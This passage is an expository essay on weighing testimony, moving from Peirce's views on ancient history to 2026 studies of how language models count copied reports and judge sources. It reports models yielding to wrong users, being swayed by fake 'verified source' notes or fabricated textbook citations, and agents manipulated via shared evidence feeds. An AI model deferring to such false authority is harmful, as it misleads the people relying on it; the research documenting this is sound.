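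An example with invented numbers shows what is right in the argument about marvels. Suppose something odd happens to 1 in 1,000 people, and chroniclers write about half of these cases. They also invent such stories about 1 in 10,000 of everyone else. A million people would then yield 500 true stories and 100 false ones, so a given story has an 83% chance of being true. A critic who knew that a sixth of the stories were false might treat that share as the chance of a false report, set it against the prior of 1 in 1,000, and conclude that any given story was almost certainly false. This would count the event's rarity twice, because the share of false stories already reflects it.

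The correct calculation compares the chance that a chronicler writes the story if the event happened (1/2) with the chance if it did not (1/10,000). The ratio is 5,000, and multiplying it by the prior odds gives 5 to 1, which agrees with the count of stories. Bayes' rule can thus include selection, and the prior still matters when it does. Selection may also count against a story. If the chroniclers invented marvels about 1 person in 100, there would be about 10,000 false stories to 500 true ones. Peirce was right that historians must consider why a story was written down, but he went too far in treating selection as a reason to disregard the story's improbability. Later copying can add another filter, since people choose which old texts to preserve.

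He also objected to the probabilities themselves. An insurer's probability is based on many recorded deaths, while a professor's feeling that something was unlikely in ancient Greece may reflect only the professor's preconceptions. Peirce had made a related argument in 1878, which Daudé's *Le pragmaticisme et la question du témoignage* (2011) explains with a slightly altered example. If we know nothing about the hair colour of some extraterrestrials, and we treat complete ignorance as a probability of one half, then the chance that their hair colour lies in a given small sector of a colour wheel is one half. The same is true of a second small sector that doesn't overlap the first, so their hair colour would be certain to lie in one of the two, which is absurd.

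The example refutes a rule for turning ignorance into numbers, but Bayes' rule doesn't require one. Daudé suggests that Peirce may have concentrated too much on the arbitrary prior, which is not the decisive part of Bayesian reasoning. This is true when the testimony is strong. With four independent witnesses, priors of 1 to 1,000 and 1 to a million both lead to near-certainty. But if there is a 1-in-1,000 chance of deception, the first prior leads to about even odds and the second to about 1 to 1,000. A careful person would then have to say that the answer depends on the prior, and would need good grounds for choosing one. Delbrück's arithmetic about Xerxes' marching column provides such grounds.

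Peirce thought the figures for witnesses were even worse than the priors. A die shows each face equally often because many small causes combine in every throw, but a false report usually has a single cause, which a historian can try to identify. A witness also reports a given event only once, and the next report will be on another subject, in which the witness has a different interest. Peirce argued that witnesses therefore have no general rate of truthfulness, and that such a rate would be of little use anyway, because historians need to know which statements are false rather than how many.

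This is a good argument against giving a witness one fixed score. It has less force against the likelihood ratio, which concerns a particular report made in particular circumstances. Laplace's witness lied no more often after betting on number 79, but his announcement of that number lost most of its value as evidence. Estimating the ratio means asking how this particular mistake or lie might have come about, which is what Peirce wanted historians to do. The estimate will usually be rough, so a range represents it more accurately than a single figure like 99%.

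The objection Peirce ranked highest was that calculation cannot add to our knowledge of the world, because it only draws out what the assumptions already contain. In the deception example, three witnesses made the event about as likely as not on the original assumptions, and further calculation would not have revealed that they might all have been deceived. Bayes' rule can compare explanations only after someone has thought of them.

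Peirce also argued from results, believing that excavations at Troy and Mycenae and in Egypt had shown the critics to be wrong in nearly every case. He admitted that he lacked the knowledge to judge this and was relying on what he had casually heard. By his own argument, such hearsay is a poor sample, since a dig that overturns expert opinion makes a better story than one that confirms it.

### Explaining why the testimony exists

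In Peirce's alternative, the historian starts with a hypothesis that would make the surprising facts unsurprising, a step Peirce called abduction. The historian then works out what else would be true if the hypothesis were correct and checks these predictions against facts that played no part in suggesting it. If the predictions are wrong, the historian revises the hypothesis or tries another.

Peirce added several rules for ancient history. A hypothesis must explain all the related facts, so a historian who calls a report false must also explain how people came to make it. Historians should start with the hypothesis that the main testimonies are true and keep it until the evidence conclusively refutes it. They should split a hypothesis into parts and test each one separately. Probabilities should influence which hypothesis they choose only if those probabilities are objective and very high.

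Delbrück's treatment of the Persian invasion fits most of this well, because he judged the route Herodotus described separately from his numbers and explained how the Greeks came to exaggerate.

Peirce tested the method on a story about Aristotle's manuscripts. According to the Greek geographer Strabo, the manuscripts passed to Neleus, whose heirs hid them in a cellar, where damp and insects damaged them for more than a century. A book collector called Apellicon bought them and filled the gaps badly, and the Roman general Sulla later carried them off to Rome. German critics rejected the story. Peirce noted that Strabo was in a good position to know, because he had studied under Tyrannion, the scholar who received the library in Rome. The story would also explain why the surviving works read like rough notes, although ancient readers praised Aristotle's polished style.

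He then reasoned that if the works came from a damaged stack of separate sheets, garbled or misplaced passages should appear at intervals of about one sheet. To find the length of a sheet, he counted the lines in nineteen short books attributed to Aristotle. Eleven were close to a multiple of 68 lines long, and he put the probability of this happening by chance below 1 in 500. But he had not predicted the number 68. Searching through many possible lengths makes a good fit easier to find by luck, so the result is weaker than it looks.

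When he examined one book for damage, he found two passages that he thought someone had corrupted. The next damage should have been 70 lines after each, but the text there was perfectly clear. He explained that these later passages were so plain that even Apellicon could have restored them correctly. That may be true, but if both damaged and clear text fit his prediction, checking the text is a weak test of it.

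The case of Egypt's earliest kings supported his approach better. In the 1890s the archaeologist Flinders Petrie had cast doubt on what was known of the first three dynasties. Several ancient king lists agreed closely about them, and some scholars took this as proof of the lists' value. Petrie answered that nearly all the lists dated from one period, the reigns of Sety I and his son Ramesses II, which he placed some three thousand years after the earliest kings. He also observed that the lists gave 27 kings over 779 years, but he could find no more than half a dozen tombs for them.

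Peirce later said that Petrie had treated these dynasties as mythical. That was a little unfair, because Petrie thought the lists preserved traditions about real rulers. Peirce, who was writing a history of science, argued that the dynasties and their first king, Menes, were historical. Before Peirce had finished the history, Petrie excavated royal tombs of the First Dynasty at Abydos and identified one as the tomb of Menes. Historians still disagree about which of the early kings Menes was, but they no longer doubt that the dynasty existed.

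Petrie was right that lists with a common source do not confirm each other, but he gave too little weight to the possibility that the source was good. If the royal scribes had older records, even a single list could be strong evidence. The missing tombs were weak evidence against the kings' existence as long as a major cemetery had not been properly explored. Testing the lists by looking for the kings' tombs was more useful than counting the lists or dismissing them.

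Peirce claimed that later discoveries had tested his historical guesses against the views of the leading authorities five times, and that he had been right every time. Five successes that he counted himself are weak evidence of how often the method would work for others.

In practice, Peirce's method has more in common with Bayesian reasoning than he allowed. He told historians to test those consequences that would be "very unlikely or surprising in case the hypothesis were not true". If the hypothesis makes such a consequence likely, observing it is evidence with a high likelihood ratio. He also demanded an explanation of the testimony, which helps to estimate how probable the report would be if it were false.

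The rule that historians should first suppose the testimony to be true is harder to carry over. Peirce meant it as an efficient way to organize research that might take generations, and he said that belief had no place in science. He set aside what to believe when a decision cannot wait, which he considered the harder problem. Anyone who has to answer today can still use his rule to decide what to check first, but starting from the hypothesis that Herodotus was right about five million people does not make it probable that he was.

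## How models count repeated reports

Language models, like historians, can mistake reports with a common source for independent ones. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) describes a simulation of this mistake that kept the number of reports at sixteen and varied only the number of independent pieces of evidence behind them. A formula that treated all sixteen reports as independent was overconfident when they shared an origin, but not when each had its own.

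Much of what an AI research assistant reads is copied. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) describes a search for overlapping five-word sequences in a random sample of 200,000 English news articles from 2017 to 2019, which linked 18.9% of the articles to a near-copy at another outlet. The true share is probably higher, because the sample held only about 28% of the collection and many articles' copies fell outside it. Of 150 linked pairs the researchers classified, 52 were news agency stories, 40 came from newspapers with the same owner, 22 were syndicated and 8 reproduced a press release. Most of the rest were false matches caused by shared boilerplate such as login pages, but removing the boilerplate left the overall share at 18.9%.

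### Three copies of one story

Metales and colleagues then tested whether language models treat copies of a report as confirmation. They wrote claims about invented people, such as the city where someone called Ta Tasken was born, so that no model could know the answer from training. Four models judged each claim true or false after reading one or more short reports from invented outlets. The researchers had decided which claims counted as false, but nothing in the reports indicated this, and the models accepted true and false claims at nearly the same rates. Without any report, the models accepted at most 1% of the false claims.

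The table gives the share of 80 false claims that each model accepted.

| Reports shown to the model | Llama 3.2 (3B) | phi4 (14B) | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One report | 6% | 21% | 93% | 64% |
| Three identical copies | 71% | 90% | 100% | 76% |
| Ten identical copies | 44% | 50% | 100% | 85% |
| Three reports in different words | 34% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Three copies, with a note that they reprint one wire story | 74% | 82% | 79% | 0% |
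| Ten copies, with the same note | 51% | 57% | 20% | 0% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash may have been reasonable to believe a single report of a false claim, because news reports of someone's birthplace are usually right, and a mistaken report could have named any of many cities, as in Price's lottery. Comparing one report with three copies of it is more informative. With three copies, phi4 changed its answer from false to true on 55 of the 80 claims and never changed it the other way. Llama 3.2 did the same on 52. A reprint can add a little evidence, since an editor chose to run the story, but hardly enough to justify so many changes.

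Gemini 2.5 Pro counted copies to some extent, although it looks much better on this comparison, where its rise from 64% to 76% was not statistically significant. The comparison allowed only "true" or "false" as answers, which hid some of the effect. When the researchers also allowed "unsure", Pro answered "true" to 11% of the claims after one report, 59% after three copies and 100% after three differently worded reports from different outlets.

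The smaller models also responded to the names of the outlets. When all three copies came from one outlet, Llama 3.2 accepted none of the claims and phi4 accepted 62%. Both models accepted fewer claims after ten copies than after three. Prompt length doesn't explain the drop in phi4, which still accepted 93% when three copies appeared among seven unrelated reports. Some of phi4's answers to ten copies ran past the length limit and counted as rejections, but leaving those out only raises its acceptance from 50% to 61%. The cause of the drop remains unclear.

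A note telling the models that the copies came from one wire story had little effect on Llama 3.2 or phi4, but it led Gemini 2.5 Pro to accept none of the claims. This was an overcorrection, because three reprints of a wire story still amount to one report, and Pro had accepted 64% of the claims when given one report. With the note, Pro also rejected every true claim about an invented person. Metales and colleagues conclude that Pro treated the note as a warning instead of using it to count sources.

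Two further tests support that reading. A false note saying the copies were independent did not significantly increase Pro's acceptance of them. But a note saying three differently worded reports were rewrites of one story cut its acceptance from 100% to 36%. Pro responded to information about the reports' origins mainly when it gave a reason for doubt. A table showing the same wire-story number beside each report worked almost as well as the note, cutting acceptance of the three copies to 1%, so Pro did not need an explicit instruction.

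Copies had a smaller effect when the claims contradicted facts that models already knew. Pro accepted 6% of such falsehoods with no report, 16% with three copies and 31% with three differently worded reports. For phi4, the figures were 7%, 24% and 25%. Prior knowledge should restrain belief in false reports, but it also restrained belief in true ones. When the reports described genuine changes to known facts, Pro's acceptance rose from 6% to 11% with copies and to 41% with different wordings. The models' knowledge made them more cautious about surprising reports, but not much better at telling the true ones from the false.

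### When the dependence is known

The news experiment had no exact probability that counted as the correct answer. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, built an artificial problem that has one. The problem also covers the common case between copying and independence, where reports from one source share some but not all of their errors.

Each problem has a hidden state that is either 1 or 0, with a stated prior probability. Two sources independently read the state, and either may misread it. Each source then sends three reports of its reading, and each report may introduce a new error. If a source misread the state, all three of its reports are likely to be wrong.

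The researchers varied the correlation between the errors of reports from the same source, setting the two kinds of error so that each report was right 65% of the time at every correlation. At a correlation of 0, the sources read the state perfectly and all errors arise in the individual reports, so the reports are independent despite sharing a source label. At a correlation of 1, the individual reports add no errors, so the second and third repeat the first.

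One of their problems shows how the exact answer works. The prior is 50% and the correlation is 0.3, so each source reads the state correctly with probability 0.749, and each report misstates that reading with probability 0.199. The first source sends three reports of "1", and the second sends two of "1" and one of "0".

The first source's three reports could arise because its reading was 1 and every report was accurate, or because its reading was 0 and every report was wrong. Adding up both possibilities gives the probability of seeing "1" three times:

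- If the state is 1, it is 0.749 × 0.801³ + 0.251 × 0.199³, or about 0.387.
- If the state is 0, it is 0.251 × 0.801³ + 0.749 × 0.199³, or about 0.135.

The likelihood ratio is therefore about 2.87. Three independent reports would have had a ratio of (0.65/0.35)³, or about 6.4. The same calculation for the second source gives 1.86, the same as for a single report. Since the two sources are independent, their ratios multiply to about 5.3, which gives an 84% probability that the state is 1. Counting all six reports as independent would have given 92%.

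Shao and colleagues gave 2,976 such problems to four commercial models, along with the generator's rules and all its probabilities. Claude Opus 5.5 came within 0.001 of the exact probability in 2,974 of them, and GPT-6.1 Sol in 2,975. Both fully counted independent reports, ignored pure repetition, and got the cases in between right.

Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, over-counted repeated reports. The table compares the weight it gave to three agreeing reports from one source with the correct weight, both expressed as a number of independent reports. It also shows how telling Opus and Haiku to count each source once changed their error (the average squared distance from the exact probability).

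| Correlation within a source | Correct weight of three agreeing reports | Haiku's weight | Change in Opus's error | Change in Haiku's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 3.91 | +0.0440 | +0.0295 |
| 0.3 | 1.70 | 2.64 | +0.0228 | +0.0066 |
| 0.6 | 1.27 | 2.18 | +0.0123 | −0.0095 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 2.91 | 0 | −0.0302 |

At a correlation of 1, Haiku treated one report and two repetitions of it as almost three independent reports, although the prompt contained enough information to show that they were not independent. The fourth model, GPT-6 Luna, by contrast, often ignored the reports and repeated the prior, doing so in 1,578 of 2,972 valid cases.

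The gap between the models may come more from differences in working through the calculation than from differences in understanding sources. Opus and Sol could reason before answering, at a low effort setting, whereas Haiku ran with its thinking mode off and Luna with no reasoning effort. In a later run, the researchers asked for an answer without visible working. Haiku's average output fell from 189 tokens (pieces of text about as long as a short word) to 15, and the number of its answers within 0.001 of the exact one fell from 375 to 75 out of 998. Because the runs took place at different times, the change in wording may not explain the whole difference, but the drop is what we would expect if Haiku had been doing the arithmetic in its written answers.

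### Why "count each source once" can do harm

A common fix for double counting is to tell the model to count each source once. Shao and colleagues tested a version in which the model had to use each source's earliest report and ignore the other two. In the worked example, this leaves two reports of "1" and gives 78% instead of the correct 84%. If the second source's single "0" had arrived first, the rule would have given 50%.

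Opus and Sol followed the instruction in every problem, and it made them less accurate wherever the later reports contained any information. Accuracy fell most at a correlation of 0, where the rule discards four of the six independent reports. An average squared error of 0.044 corresponds to a typical error of about 21 percentage points, and both models had been almost exactly right before the instruction.

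Haiku also followed the rule closely, but for Haiku the rule helped when reports from one source were strongly correlated. At a correlation of 1, it cut Haiku's error from 0.0312 to 0.0010. Whether the instruction helps therefore depends on how the model counted reports without it, as well as on how strongly the reports are correlated. Luna improved slightly at a correlation of 0 even though it almost never followed the rule. Of the 415 problems where the rule's answer differed from the prior, Luna gave the rule's answer in 1.

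A gentler instruction avoided the damage. Models were told that copies and rewordings add nothing, that the value of other reports from one source depends on how they came about, and that they should avoid both over-counting and under-counting. With this instruction, Opus and Sol stayed within 0.001 of the exact answer in at least 2,970 of the 2,976 problems. But it helped Haiku only a little, and Haiku gained far more from the blunt rule when the correlation was high.

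Shao and colleagues relate their result to *Copies or Sources?*, an October 2026 study by Gao and colleagues that measured how models combine restated evidence from several AI agents. In that study, statements about the sources could weaken the effect of genuinely distinct documents by 0.04 to 0.12 in log odds, which cuts the odds by about 4 to 11%. The effect is small, but like Gemini 2.5 Pro's response to the wire-story note, it shows that a warning about copying can reduce trust in evidence that deserves it.

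### When the numbers are missing

Real documents do not come with a stated correlation. To approximate this, Shao and colleagues withheld the correlation and the probabilities of the two kinds of error, and described the dependence in words as one of four levels. They still supplied the prior and the reliability of a single report. Opus then came within 0.001 of the original exact answer in 319 of 998 problems, and Sol in 435. Both had done so in all 998 when given the full information.

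The exact answer depended on numbers the models no longer had, so this drop does not mean that their reasoning broke down. The weights they gave to the reports still varied with the level of dependence in roughly the right way. For example, at the level corresponding to a correlation of 0.3, Opus treated three agreeing reports as worth 1.86 independent ones, when the correct figure was 1.70.

But even here, every line in the prompt carried a source label and an identifier for its original report, so a reworded copy was as easy to spot as an exact one. In a separate test with the full probabilities, the researchers replaced one report with either a verbatim copy or a paraphrase of an earlier one. Opus and Sol gave almost identical answers in the two cases, as they should have. In the news experiment, which had no such identifiers, three rewordings persuaded Gemini 2.5 Pro much more than three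 exact copies did.

### Recognizing a common source without discounting it

A model may also identify a common source and still count it twice. Krishna, Harit and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* using medical research, where one clinical trial often leads to several papers. A later paper may add useful detail about the same patients, but it is not a second trial.

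One case concerns erenumab, a drug that prevents migraine. The model first received results from a trial called STRIVE. There were two other papers: a later analysis of the STRIVE patients and the main report of a separate trial, ARISE. In one task, the model saw both papers and had to say which added independent evidence. In another, with no memory of the first, it saw the STRIVE results and one of the two papers, and judged how well they supported the claim that erenumab reduces migraines. As part of that judgement, it recorded whether the added paper independently corroborated the claim.

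In the first task, GPT-5.5 picked the separate trial in all ten attempts at each of three cases, on migraine, asthma and kidney disease, whichever order the papers came in. In the second task, it wrongly marked the later paper from the same trial, which had a new title and new details, as independent corroboration in all five attempts at each case. However, it correctly handled exact repeats of a passage and inputs that added nothing in all 45 attempts across nine cases.

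These totals overstate the amount of evidence, because the fifteen attempts are repeated runs of only three cases. The experiment also shows only that GPT-5.5 misdescribed the evidence on a form, not how overconfident it became. Krishna and colleagues scored the form entry rather than the model's confidence because a second paper can legitimately strengthen the support for a claim without being a second trial. Even so, a research assistant misinforms its readers about something important if it tells them that two independent trials agree when there was only one.

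The two tasks are also hard to compare because their instructions differed. The instructions for picking the independent paper explained that a follow-up or subgroup analysis of the same study does not count as independent. The basic instructions for judging the claim did not explain this, so GPT-5.5 may have understood "independent corroboration" more loosely there, as support from another publication.

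GPT-5.5 did better when the researchers gave it the rule, which fits this explanation. They told it to group papers by their underlying trial and not to count several reports of one trial as independent studies. In two new cases, on HIV treatment and lung cancer, this reduced its false claims of independent support from four out of five attempts to none. It still credited the separate trial in all five attempts in both cases, so it had not simply become more sceptical, as Gemini 2.5 Pro did with the wire-story note.

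The grouping instruction came with trial and group identifiers, but GPT-5.5 may not have needed them. When the researchers stated the rule without any group label in a test on septic shock treatments, the model handled all 20 attempts correctly. It apparently could recognize that two papers described one trial, but needed a reminder to do so. When the researchers only reordered the original instructions, the error still appeared in 16 of 20 attempts.

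A reminder did not work for every model. Qwen3-4B, a much smaller model, also picked out the separate trial in every attempt, but after the grouping instruction it still counted the same trial twice in all five attempts in both new cases. A looser understanding of the word "independent" cannot fully explain this model's behaviour, which is closer to what Kawada and Kellis found when models adopted answers they had rejected as judges.

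### Finding the common source

Opus and Sol scored almost perfectly while GPT-5.5 made errors, which may reflect differences in their tasks as well as in the models. Opus and Sol received a complete account of how the reports were related and only had to calculate, whereas GPT-5.5 had to notice for itself that the relation between the papers mattered. Neither experiment required a model to suspect that some documents in a set had a common source and work out which ones.

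An AI research assistant faces that problem. Web pages about Xerxes' army, for example, don't identify Herodotus as the original source of their figures. But the assistant could notice that several pages give exactly 2,641,610 fighting men. Independent estimates would be very unlikely to agree to the last digit, so the match is strong evidence of copying.

A little evidence suggests that models can use clues of this kind. When Metales and colleagues attributed the three identical reports to Reuters, the Associated Press and BBC News, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 50% of the claims, compared with 76% for invented outlets. Phi4's acceptance fell from 90% to 55%, possibly because identical text from three competitors is suspicious. When the reports were worded differently, the famous names made no difference, and Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 97%. The models were given only short statements of the claim,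 and three differently worded statements from three outlets could well have been independent, so this result isn't good evidence that the models failed to detect copying.

Full articles contain more clues about copying, including agency credits, datelines, publication times and shared quotations. Yet programs designed to find copies miss many of them. The method based on overlapping words found 92% of lightly edited reprints but none of the articles that three language models had rewritten. Metales and colleagues then compared the names, numbers and quotations in pairs of articles, expecting a rewrite to keep most of them and independent reporting to add new ones. This caught 91% of phi4's rewrites and wrongly flagged 1 of 100 pairs of independent reports.

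It did far worse on ordinary journalism, catching only 11 of the 63 pairs of articles (17%) that shared a source. Journalists who rewrite a wire story or press release usually add names and figures of their own, which makes the result look like independent reporting. It may be partly independent, because the additions can be real evidence even when the central claim is borrowed. This is the intermediate case in Shao and colleagues' problems, except that the correlation is not given.

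Removing the copies that a program can detect still helps. Metales and colleagues inserted claims into real news articles and showed phi4 only one report from each group of detected copies. Its acceptance of false claims spread through rewrites fell from 67% to 14%, while its acceptance of true claims fell by only 2.4 percentage points. Llama 3.2's acceptance of true claims fell by about 10 points, because repetition had been increasing its acceptance of those as well. When two outlets had agreed on the same falsehood without copying each other, removing copies made little difference, and phi4 accepted 62% of those claims before and 61% after.

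A model given the original material may still fail to trace reports back to it. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026), several AI agents drew on a shared feed of evidence, so their agreement could look like independent confirmation. Majority votes accepted rumours more than half the time, as did a judge model with access to the original material. As agents summarized and passed on each other's reports, they could come to present one agent's inference as established fact. The researchers suggest that agents record which passages support each conclusion and which connections an agent supplied itself. Such a record would give later agents the kind of information that Opus and Sol used well, but a person or model would first have to compile it accurately.

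## How models weigh the reliability of a source

Tracing reports to their sources shows how many witnesses there are, but not how reliable each one is. Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010), in *Epistemic Vigilance*, argue that people have a set of mental abilities, which they call epistemic vigilance, for guarding against misinformation from others. It is the opposite of blind trust, but not of trust itself. They compare it to walking down a crowded street, where people feel safe partly because they watch where everyone else is going.

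A listener can check a message's content or its source. Checking the content means comparing it with what the listener already believes, as Delbrück did when he calculated the length of the Persian column. Checking the source means asking whether the speaker is competent enough to have real information and benevolent enough to want to share it. Competence and benevolence both depend on the topic and the occasion. For example, Joan is a good guide to Japanese prints, but less so when she is selling one.

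What the listener knows about the speaker helps to set the likelihood ratio, because incompetence and dishonesty both make a false report more likely.

### Recognizing the better source and relying on it

A source's past accuracy is the most direct evidence of its reliability. In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) tested whether models use it. They wrote 500 scenarios in which sources reported on matters such as a schedule, a location or the custody of an object. In the central test, two sources supported different answers. Later checks had confirmed seven of one source's eight earlier reports and four of the other's eight. The researchers then swapped the records, changed nothing else and measured how much the model's choices changed. In a separate conversation, they asked the model which source had the better record.

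Eight of the thirteen models identified the better source at least 98% of the time. Yet among those eight, the swap changed between none and all of the choices, depending on the model. The table shows results for four of them on the 300 most tightly controlled scenarios. Its last column compares reports based on separate observations with reports based on the same observation.

| Model | Picked out the better source | Change in choices when the records were swapped | Change in choices when the reports were independent |
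|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100 points | 0.7 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33 points | 55 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 points | 70.2 points |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0 points | 0.4 points |

GPT-6 Sol followed the better record every time, while GPT-5.4 responded mainly to independence. Claude Opus 4.7 used both, and Qwen3.8-27B barely used either. GPT-6 Sol did respond to independence in another test, where its choices shifted by 42 points depending on whether two messengers passed on the same observation or two separate ones.

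These figures measure influence rather than correctness, because the researchers deliberately left the conflicts unresolved and no answer counts as right. Taken alone, the records favour one side, since a source that is right seven times in eight has a likelihood ratio of 7 between two answers, and a source that is right half the time has a ratio of 1. But eight reports are a small sample, and the scenarios contained other clues. A choice between two answers also can't show smaller changes in confidence. A model whose confidence in A fell from 90% to 60% after the swap would still choose A, and would seem to have ignored the records.

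Changing the order of the reports in the text, without changing when the events happened, shifted Qwen3.5-27B's choices by 44 points, although the order has no bearing on which report is true.

Zhang and colleagues then tried changing how three Qwen models used the evidence. Restating the relevant facts raised the effect of the swap from 1 to 26 points in Qwen3.5-27B, and from 5 to 14 in Qwen3.6-27B. Arranging the same facts in a ledger added little. When the ledger also included an explicit principle for weighing evidence, the effect rose by a further 39 and 47 points, to about 65 in both models. Like GPT-5.5 with the papers from one clinical trial, these two models had the information but needed a rule for using it. The smaller Qwen3.5-9B still did not use the records, but the principle made it more sensitive to independence. All three models stayed 100% accurate on scenarios where a trusted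 record settled the question.

### Official sources and repeated ones

Few web pages show how often their author has been right, so a research assistant often has to judge a source by its type. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) studied this in 13 open-weight models. Each model saw two tables about the same invented person, building or product. The tables gave different but equally plausible versions of one detail, such as a date of birth. The researchers recorded the probability the model gave to each version, first without naming any sources and then with the tables attributed to invented ones.

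The models favoured government agencies most, then newspapers, then private individuals and social media users. Eleven of the 13 models ranked both agencies and newspapers above both private individuals and social media users. They also favoured newspapers with a larger circulation and users with more followers, while a source's age, gender or academic title made little difference.

Repetition reversed this ranking. When a table from one social media user appeared twice, all the models favoured it over a single table from a government agency. This shifted the probabilities by 30 points on average, almost as much as adding a second table from a different user (34 points). But when one table carried both users' names, the shift was only 6 points and the models still favoured the agency's table. The models therefore responded much more to repeated text than to the number of people behind it,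 which fits what Metales and colleagues found with copied news reports.

Telling the models to consider credibility and disregard simple repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking. Schuster and colleagues therefore retrained Gemma-3-4B, one of the smallest models. They trained a copy of it to give the same probabilities when a table was repeated as the unchanged model gave when the table appeared once. They then combined this training with a prompt about credibility.

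After training, the effect of repetition fell by 79.2%, from 45.9 to 9.55 points, in conflicts between a government source and a table with no source. The model's preference for the government fell from 29.6 to 21.5 points, which is 72.5% of its original size. In conflicts between government and social media, the effect of repetition fell from 33.2 to 7.2 points. The training had used only newspapers and private individuals as sources, so the improvement extended to new types of source.

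However, this remedy makes a model consistent with its earlier preferences, which may be wrong. Schuster and colleagues accept that no ranking of sources is right in every context. They cite a 1951 experiment in which Americans found an individual, the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, more credible on atomic submarines than a newspaper, the Soviet *Pravda*. Two users sharing one table had barely affected the original models, and the retrained model treated two users with a table each more like this case. It may therefore give too little weight to a real second witness.

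With real sources, models take some account of the topic. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) asked twelve models to choose between research papers with equivalent content but different journal names. The models chose the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time for papers on health, but 19% of the time for papers on computer vision. Considering the topic is a sensible way to judge competence, but models' preferences can also depend on superficial features of a name. GPT-4.1-Nano preferred the Associated Press's fact-checking service in 80% of comparisons that gave its name, but in only 53% of those that gave its X handle.

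A model's stated opinion of a source also does not reliably predict how the model will use it. When Schuster and colleagues asked models directly which of two sources was more credible, the answers significantly contradicted the models' behaviour in 38 of 195 comparisons. *Labels, Sources and Routes* (2026) describes a smaller gap. Labelling an answer as the model's own raised its reliability rating by 0.1 on a seven-point scale, but the model corrected the wrong answers every time under either label.

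### Claims of authority

Some sources simply assert that they are reliable. Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, added a note to trivia questions saying that a "verified source" gave a particular wrong answer. In seven of eight models, the note overturned 45% to 88% of previously correct answers. In most of the models, it had a larger effect than a user who claimed to be an expert and gave the same wrong answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted both.

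Kumar and Chopra also looked for patterns of activity associated with each kind of claim in three open-weight models. Removing the pattern for sources reduced agreement with wrong sources by 65 to 80 percentage points, but had much less effect on agreement with wrong users. Training a model to disagree with users when they are wrong may therefore leave it just as deferential to documents, which make up most of what a research assistant reads.

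Models also need to accept valid corrections, as well as resist false claims. Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026) tested both in *Correction or Manipulation?*. For each of seven models, they collected questions the model consistently answered correctly and questions it consistently answered wrongly. A simulated user then disagreed, pushing towards a wrong answer when the model was right and the right answer when it was wrong. Some users only disagreed, claimed expertise or repeated themselves. Others cited a textbook without saying what was in it. The researchers made up the textbook when the user was wrong and named a real one when the user was right.

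They measured discernment with a formula from signal detection theory, a method for analysing yes-or-no decisions. Let H be the share of conversations in which the model gives way to a user who is right, and F the share in which it gives way to a user who is wrong. Then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where z converts each share into a position on the normal curve. A model that gives way equally often in both cases has a d′ of 0. One that gives way to 84% of users who are right and 50% of those who are wrong has a d′ of about 1. A separate measure, called bias, records how readily the model gives way overall.

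GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6 Luna Pro did best, with a d′ between 1.5 and 1.8, and gave way to wrong users in at most 25% of conversations. DeepSeek-V3.2 and three Ministral models gave way to wrong users more than half the time and had a d′ below 0.9. Llama 3.3 70B gave way at least 96% of the time whether the user was right or wrong, so it would have looked excellent if the researchers had counted only the valid corrections it accepted.

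Five of the seven models were more willing to give way when the user cited a textbook than when the user simply disagreed. In DeepSeek-V3.2 and the Ministral models, citations also lowered d′, which measures how well a model tells right users from wrong ones. Real books always accompanied correct answers, so the experiment cannot separate their effects, and a model might have recognized the real titles. But recognizing them should have raised d′. Since it fell in these four models, the mere form of a citation probably persuaded them.

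Basta and colleagues also told three models to change an answer only for reasons that survived a fresh check. When users claimed authority, this instruction cut how often Llama gave in to users who were wrong from 97% to 11%, but it also cut how often Llama accepted valid corrections from 99% to 38%. GPT-6 Luna changed its answers less often but got no better at telling valid corrections from wrong ones. Only Llama improved at this, and part of its gain may reflect that it no longer agreed with almost everyone.

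Models did better when they had a reliable sign to go by. In a second experiment, they acted as customer-support agents, and a system message stated whether the customer had passed an identity check. Five of the seven models, including Llama, never changed an account without a successful check, whatever the customer said.

### Whether the speaker's identity should count

Loi (2026), in *Epistemic Constitutionalism*, argues that a model should ignore a source's name and title only when the reader can check the claim directly. A mathematical proof, for example, is valid whoever wrote it. Names and titles can mislead, but when readers cannot check a claim, ignoring who made it discards evidence.

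Many arguments combine logic with premises that rest on someone's word. Loi would have a model consider the author only when it assesses those premises, and judge the logic independently. For example, the result of Delbrück's arithmetic depends on its logic and its starting figures, and only the figures might have to be taken on his word.

Loi also separates the questions of whether an argument is strong, whether its source is credible, and whether the source really made it, which are easy to confuse. In an experiment Loi reports, GPT-6 Sol rated the strength of short arguments about AI policy from 0 to 1. It gave a national-security argument an average of 0.64 when it was attributed to the College Republicans, but 0.36 when it was attributed to CODEPINK, an anti-war group. A civil-rights argument scored 0.72 and 0.74 with the same two attributions, so the model was not simply marking CODEPINK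 down. In its written evaluation, GPT-6 Sol questioned whether CODEPINK would make the national-security argument. That is a reasonable doubt about the attribution, but it does not make the argument weaker.

### Testimony against the speaker's interest

A tobacco executive who admits that smoking is harmful seems more believable than one who denies it. Bayes' rule explains why. Suppose a speaker would make a claim 90% of the time if it were true. If it were false, the speaker would make it 2% of the time by honest mistake and 28% of the time as a profitable lie. The claim has a likelihood ratio of 0.90/0.30, or 3. If the claim would instead cost the speaker money, the motive for that lie disappears, and the ratio rises to 0.90/0.02, or 45.

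Speaking against one's interest is evidence of honesty but not of competence, because an honest source can still be mistaken. A Greek veteran who said that Xerxes' army was small would have made the Greek victory less impressive, so he would deserve more trust than one who spoke of millions. But he might still have misjudged the army's size.

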